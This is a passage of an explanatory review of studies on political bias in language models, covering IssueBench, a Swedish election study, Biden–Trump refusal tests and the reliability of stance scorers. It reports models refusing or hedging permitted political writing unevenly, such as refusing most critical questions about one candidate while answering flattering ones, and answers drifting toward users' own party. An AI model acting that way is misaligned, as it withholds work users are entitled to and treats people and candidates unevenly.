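In the extreme case, GPT-4o-mini would have opposed all 25 issues on request and supported none of them. On the remaining 187 issues, it would have complied with 167 positive prompts (89%) and 172 negative ones (92%). Under the same assumption, DeepSeek would have complied equally often with both, and Grok 3 mini would have complied more often with positive prompts. The published totals alone can't show how close this assumption is to the truth, because they don't identify the issues on which the models failed to comply.

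The number of topics without a serious "for" side is also probably larger than 25. IssueBench has fifteen issues about historical events, some of them wars, and it lists both political corruption and government corruption. In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) criticises the method for producing positions that hardly anyone holds, such as "climate change is good". A handful of such topics would account for the five-issue gap that remains between support and opposition in GPT-4o-mini.

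IssueBench is therefore good evidence that models have no general difficulty writing against things, but weak evidence that they write against a position more easily than for it on questions that divide voters.

### The pull of the default stance

The neutral prompts show which side a model takes when the prompt doesn't name one. GPT-4o-mini leaned in favour on 67 issues and against on 44, and wrote mostly balanced texts on 69. The issues it favoured most included helping the homeless, reducing carbon emissions and using gender-inclusive language. It rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion.

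Röttger and colleagues then checked whether these defaults predicted what happened when the prompt named a side. For each issue, they took the share of GPT-4o-mini's neutral-prompt texts that were wholly favourable. Across issues, this share correlated at 0.74 with the share of wholly favourable texts under the positive prompt, and at −0.65 with the share of wholly critical texts under the negative prompt. So the more favourable the model's default texts on an issue were, the more often it tended to write one-sided praise on request, and the less often one-sided criticism. Across all ten models in the published version, the two correlations were 0.75 and −0.58.

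These correlations reflect how one-sided the texts are as well as whether they comply. A text that is mostly rather than wholly critical lowers the second figure, even though it still does what the user asked. The crime issues probably strengthen both figures, because they sit at one extreme under every wording. The correlations may also have a common cause. People have written a great deal about why we should help the homeless and little about why we shouldn't, so a model trained on that writing could write in support of helping them by default and also produce few arguments against it, without one tendency causing the other.

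Whatever causes it, this pull can't explain why negative prompts worked better overall. GPT-4o-mini's defaults leaned in favour more often than against, so the pull should have made support the easier request. Scoring each issue +1, 0 or −1 according to its majority gives averages of +0.78 for the positive prompts, +0.11 for the neutral and −0.93 for the negative. Opposition was therefore stronger whether measured from zero (a gap of −0.15) or from the neutral baseline (−0.36). The second gap is larger because the neutral average was already above zero, so the negative prompts had further to move it.

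### 107 proposals for a Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, used the same method before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, but with far fewer topics that can't be praised. They took 97 policy proposals from three online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The proposals include free entry to state museums, more wolf hunting, a wealth tax and leaving NATO. They also translated into Swedish 77 of the IssueBench templates suited to political writing, such as speeches, opinion pieces, press releases and manifestos.

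Six models answered 24,717 prompts each in July and August 2026. This time, compliance is the average share of texts that took the requested side, with or without hedging, so splitting texts between "only" and "mostly" does not lower a model's score.

| Model | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.9% | 97.5% | 14.6 |
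| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.8% | 99.3% | 6.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 99.3% | 14.0 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 83.3% | 98.0% | 14.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 3.8 |

All six models did better when asked to oppose a proposal than when asked to support one. OpenAI's model failed to support a proposal about one time in six, and failed to oppose one about one time in fifty. The six results are not independent, though, since every model received the same proposals in the same words. DeepSeek's figures are less certain than the rest because the study leaves out the 7% of prompts for which the model returned nothing. In nearly all of those cases, it had reached the length limit before writing any visible text.

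Refusals explain little of the shortfall in most models. OpenAI's model refused 0.2% of all its prompts and Mistral's refused 0.1%. Even if all those refusals were replies to positive prompts, they would make up less than 1% of such replies, while the two models fell short by 17 and 15 points respectively. DeepSeek refused 2.9% of its prompts, and it is the only model for which refusals could account for as much as half of the shortfall. So when a request for support failed, the model usually wrote a text that was balanced or opposed the candidate.

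Some of the proposals are harsh, including life imprisonment for teenagers, prison for children, immediate deportation of foreigners for minor offences, and a requirement that nurses and teachers report undocumented migrants. If models avoided supporting these as they avoid praising fascism, the IssueBench explanation would apply here too.

Harsh proposals can explain only part of the gap. Every model took the requested side in at least half of its texts on at least 97.2% of the positively worded proposals, so no model fell below half on more than three of the 107. If a dozen proposals were harsh, and a model never supported three of them and supported the other nine exactly half the time, its average support would fall by 7 percentage points. That would be enough to explain the whole gap for Grok and Gemini and most of it for Claude, but only about half of it for DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI.

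The real contribution is probably smaller, because the models' responses weren't especially hostile to the harsh proposals. With a neutral prompt, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.63 on imprisoning children and +0.36 on life sentences for teenagers, on a scale from −2 to +2. Grok scored above +1 on both.

Those favourable averages may be partly due to the neutral wording, which isn't really neutral. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already asks for one side. Under this wording, no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote wholly in favour of 50 and DeepSeek of 38, while OpenAI's model still wrote balanced essays on 77. The researchers warn against reading the lack of opposition as general political support.

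When the baseline leans toward support, the gap from baseline exaggerates how far the negative prompt moved the models. Compliance is measured without a baseline, so it doesn't have this problem. The slanted phrase also remains in the positive and negative prompts, where it should make support easier and opposition harder, but the models still opposed more reliably than they supported.

One possible reason is that nearly every proposal is for a change. A writer can oppose almost any change by pointing to its cost, risks and unintended effects, but a writer supporting one has to show that this particular change would work. A balanced writer would also tend to mention drawbacks when arguing for a policy, and if those passages grow long enough, the text stops counting as support. Consistent with this, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3 mini, the newest models in IssueBench, hedged their support much more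 than their opposition.

Researchers could test the cause of the gap by rewriting each proposal as its opposite, so that "Sweden should adopt the euro" becomes "Sweden should keep the krona". If support then became easier for models than opposition, the advantage would come from defending the present arrangement. If opposition were still easier, the advantage would have more to do with the words "good idea" and "bad idea".

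### Why the Reddit result went the other way

In the Reddit experiment, GPT-4 Turbo opposed the candidate in under 30% of its comments when it posed as an opponent, but models in these two studies rarely failed to oppose. GPT-4o-mini, for example, complied with negative prompts on 197 of 212 issues. The age of the model is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, because the same company released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini less than a year apart.

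More importantly, a model given a direct writing request no longer has to infer a side from one past comment or contradict a forum full of the candidate's supporters. A noncommittal text also counts as a failure when the request states the side, though not necessarily on Reddit.

Chalkidis comes closest to isolating the effect of stating a side outright. The study sent GPT 5.4 mini requests for a piece of writing, for information, and for the model's opinion, all on the same topics. The writing prompts asked for a text supporting one side, while the information prompts only implied the user's position, for example by building a contested claim into the question. Three other models scored how far each reply leaned, from 0 (balanced) to 2 (wholly one-sided). The table gives the average lean toward the user's side for prompts that another model wrote in the style of real ones.

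| User's side | Request for writing | Request for information |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is urgent | 1.98 | 0.78 |
| Climate change is less urgent | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration should be more open | 1.82 | 0.78 |
| Immigration should be more restricted | 0.85 | −0.04 |

When the user asked for a text on one side, the model's output shifted toward that side, but only about half as far if it was the side the model favored less. When the user only implied a side, the output shifted only if the model already favored that side. An explicit instruction can therefore overcome much of a bias that would otherwise determine the output. Giving a model a role based on a past comment is closer to implying a side, so the same model could easily argue weakly as an opponent on Reddit and still write the essays requested in IssueBench.

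This is only a partial answer, since Chalkidis compared opposite sides of an issue rather than praise and criticism of one target. A default lean would explain the Reddit result only if GPT-4 leaned toward both Trump and Clinton, or toward whichever candidate the thread favoured, so the thread is the more likely source.

GPT 5.4 mini is a real example of the impartial-looking baseline described earlier. When the request gave no side, its texts averaged almost zero on both topics (0.06 toward urgency on climate and 0.00 on immigration), but when asked to take a side, it argued one twice as strongly as the other.

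### From proposals to politicians

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) comes a little closer to named politicians. It adapts IssueBench to 60 issues from American and Chinese news and tests four models in English and Chinese. Two of the issues name a leader: Xi Jinping's approach to governance, and Trump's outreach to China before his second term.

The models refused about 13% of the prompts on the Trump item, compared with about 1% on most issues. General caution about politicians doesn't easily explain the difference, because they refused only 1% of the English prompts and 3% of the Chinese ones on the Xi item. Some models may have refused the Trump prompts because they had no information about the events involved, which took place in late 2024 and early 2025. The refusal rates are based on 400 replies per issue in each language, enough for only one of the three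 wordings, probably the neutral one, so they can't show whether the models refused more often to praise or to criticize.

An older, informal test asks models for poems about presidents. Lim and Röttger recall that in 2023 users caught ChatGPT praising Joe Biden in verse and refusing to do the same for Donald Trump. Both prompts asked for support, so the episode is evidence only of favouritism between politicians. The matched set with Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, described earlier, asks for both good and bad about named politicians, but its scoring also compares one politician with the other.

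For a candidate like Alder, stating the side probably matters a great deal. A plain request for a speech against Alder should produce opposition far more often than the Reddit role did, unless the model's developer has restricted election material. The influence of the default stance should also carry over from policies to candidates, since nothing about it is specific to policies. A model whose default stance favours Alder would then include more caveats when criticising Alder than when criticising Birch.

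The advantage that opposition had in these studies is less likely to carry over to candidates. Much of the IssueBench gap came from issues such as murder and fascism, and very few candidates are as hard to praise. The advantage of arguing against change would help critics of a challenger and hurt critics of an incumbent. An advertisement against a policy such as the euro can rest on forecasts and values, but one against a candidate such as Alder usually needs claims about what the candidate did, and a model may hold back because those claims could be false or damaging.

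## Does the gap depend on which candidate is named?

Changing the candidate can reverse the gap. In 2024, 18 language models refused to list the harms of Joe Biden's policies far more often than the benefits, but refused to list the harms of Donald Trump's policies slightly less often than the benefits. Averaging the two results suggests a mild reluctance to criticise candidates that the models did not show towards either man.

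### The same questions about Biden and Trump

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models answered questions about Biden and Trump, the presumptive nominees before Biden left the race that July. The researchers wrote three questions about each man for each of 45 political topics. On abortion, for example, they asked what Biden's policies were, what positive impacts they had, and what negative impacts they had. Each model answered all 270 questions ten times, giving 48,600 responses across all models.

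These questions ask for information, whereas the direct writing requests described earlier ask for a text that takes a side. A model can list a policy's harms without opposing the politician behind it. Still, the positive and negative questions differ only in valence, and someone drafting a speech against Biden might well start with the negative one.

The researchers used a separate program to detect refusals. Before running it, they replaced the candidates' names with letters, because the program was more likely to label a response as a refusal if the response mentioned Trump.

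| Question | Refused, Biden | Refused, Trump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.1% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Positive | 15.8% | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| Negative | 35.6% | 16.9% | 26.3% |
| Negative minus positive | +19.8 points | −4.1 points | +7.9 points |

Models were 20 points more likely to refuse criticism than praise when the question named Biden, but 4 points less likely when it named Trump. The last column shows the average of the two, a gap of about 8 points. The effect of asking for criticism therefore seems to depend on which candidate is named, which statisticians call an interaction. A study that tested only one of the candidates would have missed this.

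In the same data, the models refused 16.4% of the questions whose answers would help Biden (praise of Biden or criticism of Trump) and 28.3% of those whose answers would help Trump. This 12-point gap is larger than the 8-point gap between praise and criticism.

If favouring Biden were the models' only tendency, we might expect the negative question to raise refusals for him and lower them for Trump by the same amount. The 8 points are what remains after those changes cancel out. They could come from a general reluctance to criticise politicians, but two candidates are too few to show it. Extra caution about Biden alone, perhaps because he was the sitting president, would produce the same table.

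Favouritism doesn't explain the Reddit experiment, though, because GPT-4's opposition was weak there for both Trump and Clinton.

### A few models did most of the refusing

Potter and colleagues report that every model showed a pro-Biden pattern, though the size of the pattern varied widely. They published regression coefficients for each model, which can be added up to recover its refusal rates. Seven of the 18 models are shown here.

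| Model | Biden, positive | Biden, negative | Trump, positive | Trump, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 6.0% | 97.4% | 47.5% | 34.6% |
| Solar 10.7B | 14.2% | 72.0% | 15.3% | 13.6% |
| Platypus 2 70B | 7.8% | 47.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.4% | 96.9% | 41.5% | 27.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.2% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.2% | 22.5% | 23.0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

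Qwen, Solar and Platypus account for just over half of the 20-point rise in refusals from positive to negative questions about Biden. Eleven of the 18 models refused negative questions about him at least 8 points more often than positive ones. The other seven, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama 3, refused less than 3% of questions about either man, whether positive or negative. No model refused negative questions about Trump even one point more often than positive ones.

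Claude 2.1 refused 99% of the positive questions about Trump, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise. Claude Instant was similar. Excluding both models changes the averages very little, to a rise of 18.9 points for Biden and a fall of 4.4 for Trump, so this ceiling did not create the interaction.

Two open models, Vicuna and WizardLM, complicate the claim of a uniform pro-Biden pattern. Both refused to list the benefits of Biden's policies more often than those of Trump's. They refused to list the harms of Biden's policies more often still, so on balance they favoured him, but they were also generally more cautious about him. The 18 models aren't independent pieces of evidence either, because several are variants of Meta's Llama models.

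GPT-4 Turbo is the most relevant model for comparison with the Reddit experiment, which used a version of it. It listed the harms of both candidates' policies every time it was asked, so its weak opposition on Reddit can't have come from a blanket rule against criticising candidates. When the researchers made each model vote 100 times, GPT-4 Turbo chose Biden every time, as did 15 of the other 17 models, so a model can strongly prefer one candidate and still answer every critical question about him.

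### Longer answers and warmer words

The models wrote longer answers when the content helped Biden, and it made little difference whether they were asked about positive or negative impacts. On average, they wrote 170 words about the positive impacts of Biden's policies and 147 about those of Trump's. On negative impacts, they wrote 144 words for Biden and 165 for Trump. Answers that helped Biden, either by praising his policies or by criticising Trump's, were on average about 22 words longer than answers that helped Trump, while positive answers were only about 4 words longer than negative ones.

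Refusals are usually short, so part of this difference in length may just reflect the difference in refusals. But GPT-4 Turbo refused no requests and still showed the pattern, though the differences were small. In answers of roughly 300 words, it wrote 17 more words praising Biden's policies than praising Trump's, and about 15 more on the harms of Trump's policies than on the harms of Biden's.

The researchers also scored the emotional tone of each answer with a program that looks up words in a dictionary. These scores measure sentiment, not stance, but the two gap formulas apply to them in the same way.

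| Answers | Neutral | Positive | Negative | Gap from zero | Gap from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, Biden | 0.300 | 0.375 | −0.046 | +0.329 | −0.271 |
| All models, Trump | 0.117 | 0.235 | −0.120 | +0.115 | −0.119 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Biden | 0.278 | 0.339 | −0.025 | +0.314 | −0.242 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Trump | 0.127 | 0.262 | −0.042 | +0.220 | −0.034 |

For both Biden and Trump, praise is stronger than criticism under the formula that measures from zero, but weaker under the one that measures from the neutral question. Compared with the neutral question, asking about the benefits of Biden's policies raised the average tone by 0.075, while asking about the harms lowered it by 0.346. For Trump, asking about benefits raised it by 0.118 and asking about harms lowered it by 0.237.

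Biden's figures are more lopsided because the neutral answers about him were already favorable. A plain description of his policies read much like a list of their benefits, so asking the positive question changed the answers little. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about Trump shifted from neutral by nearly the same amount in both directions. In these results, naming a different candidate changes the size of the gap, but its direction depends on the choice of baseline.

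The difference in tone between the two men shrank when the question specified a side, from 0.183 for neutral questions to 0.140 for positive ones and 0.074 for negative ones. This fits the finding about issues, where an explicit instruction overrides much of a model's default stance. The difference in refusals grew instead. It was small for neutral questions and became large only when the question asked for the good or the bad.

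### Who is the most divisive candidate?

Biden's withdrawal let researchers see what happened when the Democratic candidate changed. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions from July to November 2024, repeating most questions daily. In one group of questions, they asked which candidate was the most "trustworthy", "corrupt", "decisive" and so on. They then used another model to score how far each answer pointed to Trump, Kamala Harris, Biden, someone else or nobody.

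The models associated Trump with "divisive", "corrupt" and "temperamental", but also with "charismatic". They associated Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". But the two scored about the same on "competent", "ethical", "likable", "qualified" and "trustworthy", so the models often linked Trump to negative traits more readily than they linked Harris to positive ones. Refusal rates for Biden and Trump showed a similar pattern, differing by 19 points on the negative question but only 5 on the positive one.

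These scores exclude answers that named none of the three candidates, which were more than 40% of all answers for every trait. Naming one candidate as the most corrupt also implies that the others are less corrupt, so the design can't fully separate criticism of Trump from support for Harris.

The models were especially likely to abstain on "weak", "incompetent" and "ethical", and less likely to abstain on "divisive", "popular" and "tenacious", so how often they abstained did not depend on whether the word was flattering. Polls give some evidence of whether a candidate is popular or divisive, while calling someone ethical or weak takes a more personal judgement. This difference may explain the pattern, though Cen and colleagues did not test it.

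After Harris became the nominee, she took over most of Biden's share of "charismatic", "compassionate" and "likable". But most of his share of "competent", "decisive", "qualified" and "trustworthy" went to Trump, and her own score for "ethical" fell. Party loyalty alone does not explain this, since it would predict that Harris inherited Biden's good qualities. The researchers warn against treating the nomination as the cause. Eight of the 12 models had no internet access and could not have read about it, so any change in their answers must have come from something else, such as an update by the developer.

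A model can also be more cautious about one candidate than another when a question asks for neither praise nor blame. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) had models predict how favourably voters would view each nominee in 2024. Claude 3 Haiku declined to make predictions for Harris, saying that it aimed to avoid partisan predictions, but made them for Trump. A researcher who looked only at its responses about Harris might have wrongly concluded that it declined election predictions in general.

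### False praise and false attacks

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025) comes closer to the Reddit experiment, because it gave models an attitude to adopt. The researchers told GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to view one of six world leaders, on a scale from 1 to 5, then asked how far the model agreed with false statements that glorified or attacked that leader. One false statement in Trump's favour was that he did not really lose the 2020 election, and one against him was that he faked COVID-19 to win support.

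Giving the models a more favourable attitude towards a leader made both agree much more with false praise. A hostile attitude had much less effect on GPT-4o's agreement with false attacks. It strongly raised DeepSeek's agreement for most leaders, but not for Emmanuel Macron or Xi Jinping, where the model rejected the attack whatever attitude it had been given. Chang and colleagues call this difference between praise and attacks "misinformation valence bias" and suggest that safeguards against abusive text filter out attacks more than praise.

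This test had no forum of supporters, so conformity with other users can't explain why GPT-4o responded less to a hostile attitude. The forum therefore explains less of the Reddit result than it seemed to. But the two tasks measure different things, because a critic of Trump on Reddit could simply say that he divides people, while this test asked the model to endorse a damaging falsehood. Someone who dislikes a politician can still reject an absurd accusation, and a model should probably reject it too.

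The differences between leaders are hard to interpret, because the researchers used only one false statement of praise and one false attack per leader, and the pairs are not equally believable. The praise of Biden is that he is the most competent president at international relations, which is partly an opinion, and the attack is that he stole an election by fraud. The attack on Macron is a false claim about his wife, and the praise of Vladimir Putin is that he rides bears. DeepSeek's firm defence of Macron may therefore have more to do with the claim about his wife than with Macron himself.

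### Current leaders and newer models

Tests from 2026 cover more recent models and leaders now in office, but none includes requests to write both for and against the same person. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, came closest to testing the "against" side. In March 2026, it asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, to write a protest flyer criticising a leader or government, or a limerick satirising one (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026).

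The models refused 14% of these requests for five places that allow political criticism, such as the United States and Japan, and 34% for five that punish it, such as China and Saudi Arabia. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them about Xi, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. Some models said they had a policy against criticising named world leaders but then criticised Trump.

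Trump was president when the models did this, so holding office did not protect him. This weakens the idea that models spared Biden in 2024 simply because he was president, although the models had also changed since then.

Because there were no matching requests for praise, the refusals could reflect caution about any political writing on these governments. Lim and Röttger's test suggests otherwise for Xi, since its models rarely refused English requests to write about his approach to governance. Those were different models, but the contrast suggests that criticism, or the mention of a protest, triggered the refusals.

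The board also asked yes-or-no questions about whether to support each government and whether to join a protest against it. The models were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments but more likely to advise against protesting, often mentioning the legal and physical danger to the protester. Someone who looked only at the protest answers could mistake that concern for sympathy with the government. Concern for protesters may also explain some of the refused flyers, but it hardly explains the limericks, because those prompts did not mention a protest.

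Newer models still favour some politicians over others when nobody assigns them a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) measured whether models support or oppose politicians' social media posts. Most models supported posts by American Democrats and opposed those by Republicans. For Russia, GPT-5.6 supported 4% of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17%. It supported 42% of the opposition's posts and opposed 2%. On the scale used for Alder, the averages are −0.13 for the ruling party and +0.40 for the opposition.

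Party is a more likely explanation for the American result than a preference for whoever is in opposition. The Democrats were out of power when the researchers collected these posts, but the models tested in 2024 preferred Biden while he was in office. Party doesn't fully explain the result, though, because DeepSeek supported some conservative candidates in Arizona while opposing Trump's claims about the economy.

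In ordinary use, such preferences seldom appear as explicit recommendations. Just before the November 2026 midterms, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users ask about Senate races from their own accounts. In preliminary results, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) found an explicit voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When ChatGPT could use its memory of past conversations, its answers moved about a tenth of a standard deviation toward the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. That shift is too small to explain gaps like Biden's, but it means two people can get slightly different treatment of the same candidate.

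Blanket refusals on the scale of Qwen's in 2024 are probably also rarer now. Five leading models refused between 1% and 10% of requests on the matched left- and right-coded subjects in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.

### Bias, record or coverage

A model can treat two candidates differently without being biased. If a court has convicted Alder of fraud and Birch has a clean record, a good post against Alder will be harsher than one against Birch. The candidates' records could likewise explain some of the differences in length, tone and associated traits between text about Biden and text about Trump. None of these studies held the record constant and changed only the name, so we can't tell from them how much the records explain.

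The candidates' records explain the refusals much less well. Qwen refused 97% of the questions about the harms of Biden's policies, across topics that included inflation, border security and the war in Ukraine. His critics had published objections on all of these topics, and if the objections were weak, Qwen could have explained why in its answer. The refusals probably weren't due to ignorance either, because the 18 models refused only 2% of the neutral questions about what his policies were. An even-handed model might answer every question about a politician's merits and faults, or refuse them all, but Qwen answered the flattering questions about Biden and refused nearly all the critical ones.

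Potter and colleagues also asked 11 models to choose between an unnamed Democrat and an unnamed Republican, and between unnamed Labour and Conservative candidates in Britain. The models strongly favored the Democrat and the Labour candidate. This shows that a preference can appear without Trump's personal history, but it doesn't prove that the preference is unfair, because parties have records too.

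A model's rating of a politician depends on the writing about them in its training data as well as on their record. Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek rated Xi higher when asked in Chinese than in English, though his record is the same in both languages. GPT-4o rated Biden higher in English than in Chinese. Tang describes a related study in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but answered in Chinese that it depends on the definition. Differences in the writing available in each language are a natural explanation, although a developer's restrictions could also work differently in each language.

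Within a single language, it is hard to separate the effect of a candidate's press coverage from the effect of their record, because journalists write more criticism of politicians whose records give them more to criticise. If most of the articles about Trump in a model's training data are unfavourable, the model may be repeating a prejudice, a fair judgement or some of each, and readers can't tell which from its tone alone.

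## How much of the gap could come from scoring and wording?

Scoring errors probably didn't create the whole gap in the Reddit experiment, because the scorer would have had to miss at least two in five opposing comments while catching nearly all the supporting ones. They are a bigger worry for the Swedish election study, where the gap is only 4 to 15 percentage points and the researchers published before finishing their human check of the scorer. Wording can matter even more than scoring errors. When one model wrote about climate change, building the prompts differently reversed the sign of the gap from baseline.

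### What an F1 score leaves out

In most of these studies, the scorer that labels the texts is a language model. To check its labels, researchers have human readers label a sample and compare the two sets. They usually report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of mistake. For the label "against", a true positive (TP) is a text that both the scorer and the readers label "against", a false positive (FP) is one that only the scorer labels "against", and a false negative (FN) is one that only the readers label "against".

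F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A perfect scorer gets an F1 score of 1. **Macro F1** is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose readers label 40 of 100 posts about Alder as "against". One scorer gives that label to 30 posts, 28 of them correctly, and so misses 12. Another gives it to 50 posts, 36 of them correctly, and misses 4. Both have an F1 of 0.80 for "against", but the first undercounts opposition by 10 posts and the second overcounts it by 10. F1 doesn't show the direction of the errors, which matters more than their number in a study of the gap.

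The human labels can be wrong too. Even people find it hard to label opposition expressed through criticism of a third person. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example of a tweet that contrasts Al Gore's electricity use with that of an average American house. The original annotators labelled it as agreeing that climate change is a real concern, but the label was changed to "against" on review because the tweet attacks a well-known campaigner on the issue.

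### Do scorers miss opposition?

If scorers generally overlooked opposition, every study here would understate it. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 3,006 English texts and 2,584 turns from Chinese conversations. Four are general language models, and the fifth, Jev, is a specialised model that picks from a fixed list of options. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

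| Scorer | English, against | English, for | Chinese, against | Chinese, for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.3 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.4 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.2 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.9 | 65.5 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Jev | 77.1 | 72.7 | 56.7 | 59.6 |

On the English texts, all five models scored 4 to 8 points higher on opposition than on support. The Chinese results are mixed. Strong models rarely mistook support for opposition or the reverse. GPT-5.6 did so in 35 of the Chinese turns and Claude in 101, though Jev did so in 373. Most of the stronger models' mistakes therefore involved the neutral label.

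Results for real candidates point the same way. *PolitiSky24* (2025) used a DeepSeek model to label stances toward Trump and Harris on the social network Bluesky. The model correctly labelled 91.4% of the stances against a candidate, 75.7% of those in favour and 66.8% of those that were neither. It labelled 19.2% of the "neither" cases as "favor", which leaves 14.0% as "against".

Such a scorer would make a symmetrical model seem slightly better at opposing. If half the posts under the supporting prompt support Alder, half of those under the opposing prompt oppose Alder, and the rest take no side, the scorer would report 47% support and 53% opposition.

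Those texts were written by people. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested a scorer on language models' responses to political statements. The scorer correctly labelled 97% of the responses that disagreed with a statement and 89% of those that agreed, but 14% of the responses it labelled as disagreeing should have had another label. In the test sample, it therefore counted about 44 disagreeing responses where the readers had found 39, and about 51 agreeing responses where they had found 55. The sample is small, but the scorer again overcounted opposition.

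Faulborn and colleagues got this accuracy partly by discarding every answer on which the scorer was less than 90% confident, about a third of the total. That would be risky in a study of the gap, because a scorer is probably least sure about mild or hedged texts. If one side's texts were more hedged, the filter would remove more of them.

### The Reddit labels

The scorer in the Reddit experiment may have had the opposite fault. Cirulli and colleagues gave GPT-4 one example of a labelled comment, a crude insult to the candidate marked "against", "negative" and "violent". They chose such a strong example so that the model would not refuse to label violent text. But the prompt had no example of polite criticism, so GPT-4 may have treated "against" as meaning something close to abuse.

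One result fits this suspicion. When the prompt gave no user history, GPT-4 labelled under 2% of the comments in each forum as against the candidate. A scorer with the error rates in *PolitiSky24* would have given 14% of them that label by mistake alone. So GPT-4 rarely gave the label in error, and if it made mistakes about opposition, it probably missed comments that were against the candidate.

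However, the misses would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. If the opponents really opposed the candidate in half their comments, matching the supporters, GPT-4 would have had to miss at least 40% of the opposing comments to report under 30%. It could evidently recognise real opposition, since it found plenty in the user histories from r/The_Donald. A single bad example could plausibly widen the gap by several points, but is less likely to have produced all of it.

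The labelling prompt also left out the thread. As Li and colleagues point out, a reply can take a side just by agreeing or disagreeing with the comment above it. Replies such as "No, that's exactly the problem with him" and "Well said" mean little without that comment, so leaving it out hides both opposition and support, and it is hard to say which it hides more.

Finally, GPT-4 labelled only the position on the forum's own candidate. Someone in r/The_Donald who praised Clinton without mentioning Trump might well have counted as neutral. In the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, this kind of indirect stance was about five times as common in opposition as in support, so the rule should undercount opposition. The effect here was probably small, because both invented opponents attack the candidate by name and little would have led the model to praise a rival instead. Two people could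 measure it by relabelling a few hundred of the stored comments with the threads in view.

### Where a balanced text begins

The IssueBench scorer is better documented. Röttger and colleagues had two people label 500 texts, and the two disagreed on only 14. The researchers then tried 13 models with eight scoring prompts each. The best combination reached a macro F1 of 0.77, which rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as one label. The scorer's labels are therefore more reliable for which side a text took than for how strongly it took it. Even 0.77 is slightly high, because the researchers used the same 500 texts to choose the best of the 104 combinations.

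The wording of the scoring prompt made a large difference, moving the score of the chosen model, Llama 3.1 70B, between 0.62 and 0.77. The highest-scoring prompt, as printed in the first version of the paper, contains an error. Its core example of a "2" (mostly for) is a text that is critical throughout but ends with a brief mention of the other side, which should be a "4" (mostly against). A scorer that followed this would have counted hedged opposition as support. Llama does not seem to have followed the error, because no model had a single issue on which "2" was the majority label under the negative prompts. Correcting it could only strengthen the finding that models opposed more reliably than they supported.

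The boundary of the neutral label is a more serious problem. The prompt reserves "mostly" for texts that are about 90% on one side. Chalkidis lowered this to 75%, because texts between the two thresholds have a clear side but could be labeled neutral. For example, if a model asked to support a wealth tax gives 80% of its essay to the benefits and the rest to the drawbacks, the 90% rule may count that essay as a failure to support the tax. If models add more drawbacks to supporting texts than merits to opposing ones, as several in IssueBench did, the rule makes a difference in hedging look like a difference in compliance.

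Bruinsma and colleagues used similar labels in Sweden, where a "mostly" text had to favour one side "overwhelmingly". For most models, refusals explained little of the shortfall in support, so where this boundary was set could explain a good part of it. There would still be a real difference, because the supporting essays would contain more unrequested objections, but it would be wrong to say that the models had failed to take the side.

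That study also used the same scorer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for all six models. If it too often labels Swedish essays in favour of a proposal as balanced, all six models will show the gap, so their agreement doesn't rule out a scoring error. The researchers had prepared 540 texts for two people to label, but had not completed the check when they published in September 2026. If the sample is split evenly, it has 180 texts for each wording, enough to detect a 15% error rate on the supporting essays but not a 4% one.

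Both scorers could see what the model had been asked to write. A reader who knows that an essay was meant to support a wealth tax may be quicker to see support in it, and a scoring model could have the same tendency. This would raise the compliance scores for both sides, so it would be more likely to hide a gap than to create one. Both studies also capped texts at 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments), and the Swedish study scored texts that broke off at the limit. Caveats often come at the end, so the limit may have cut some of them off.

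### Refusal detectors and word lists

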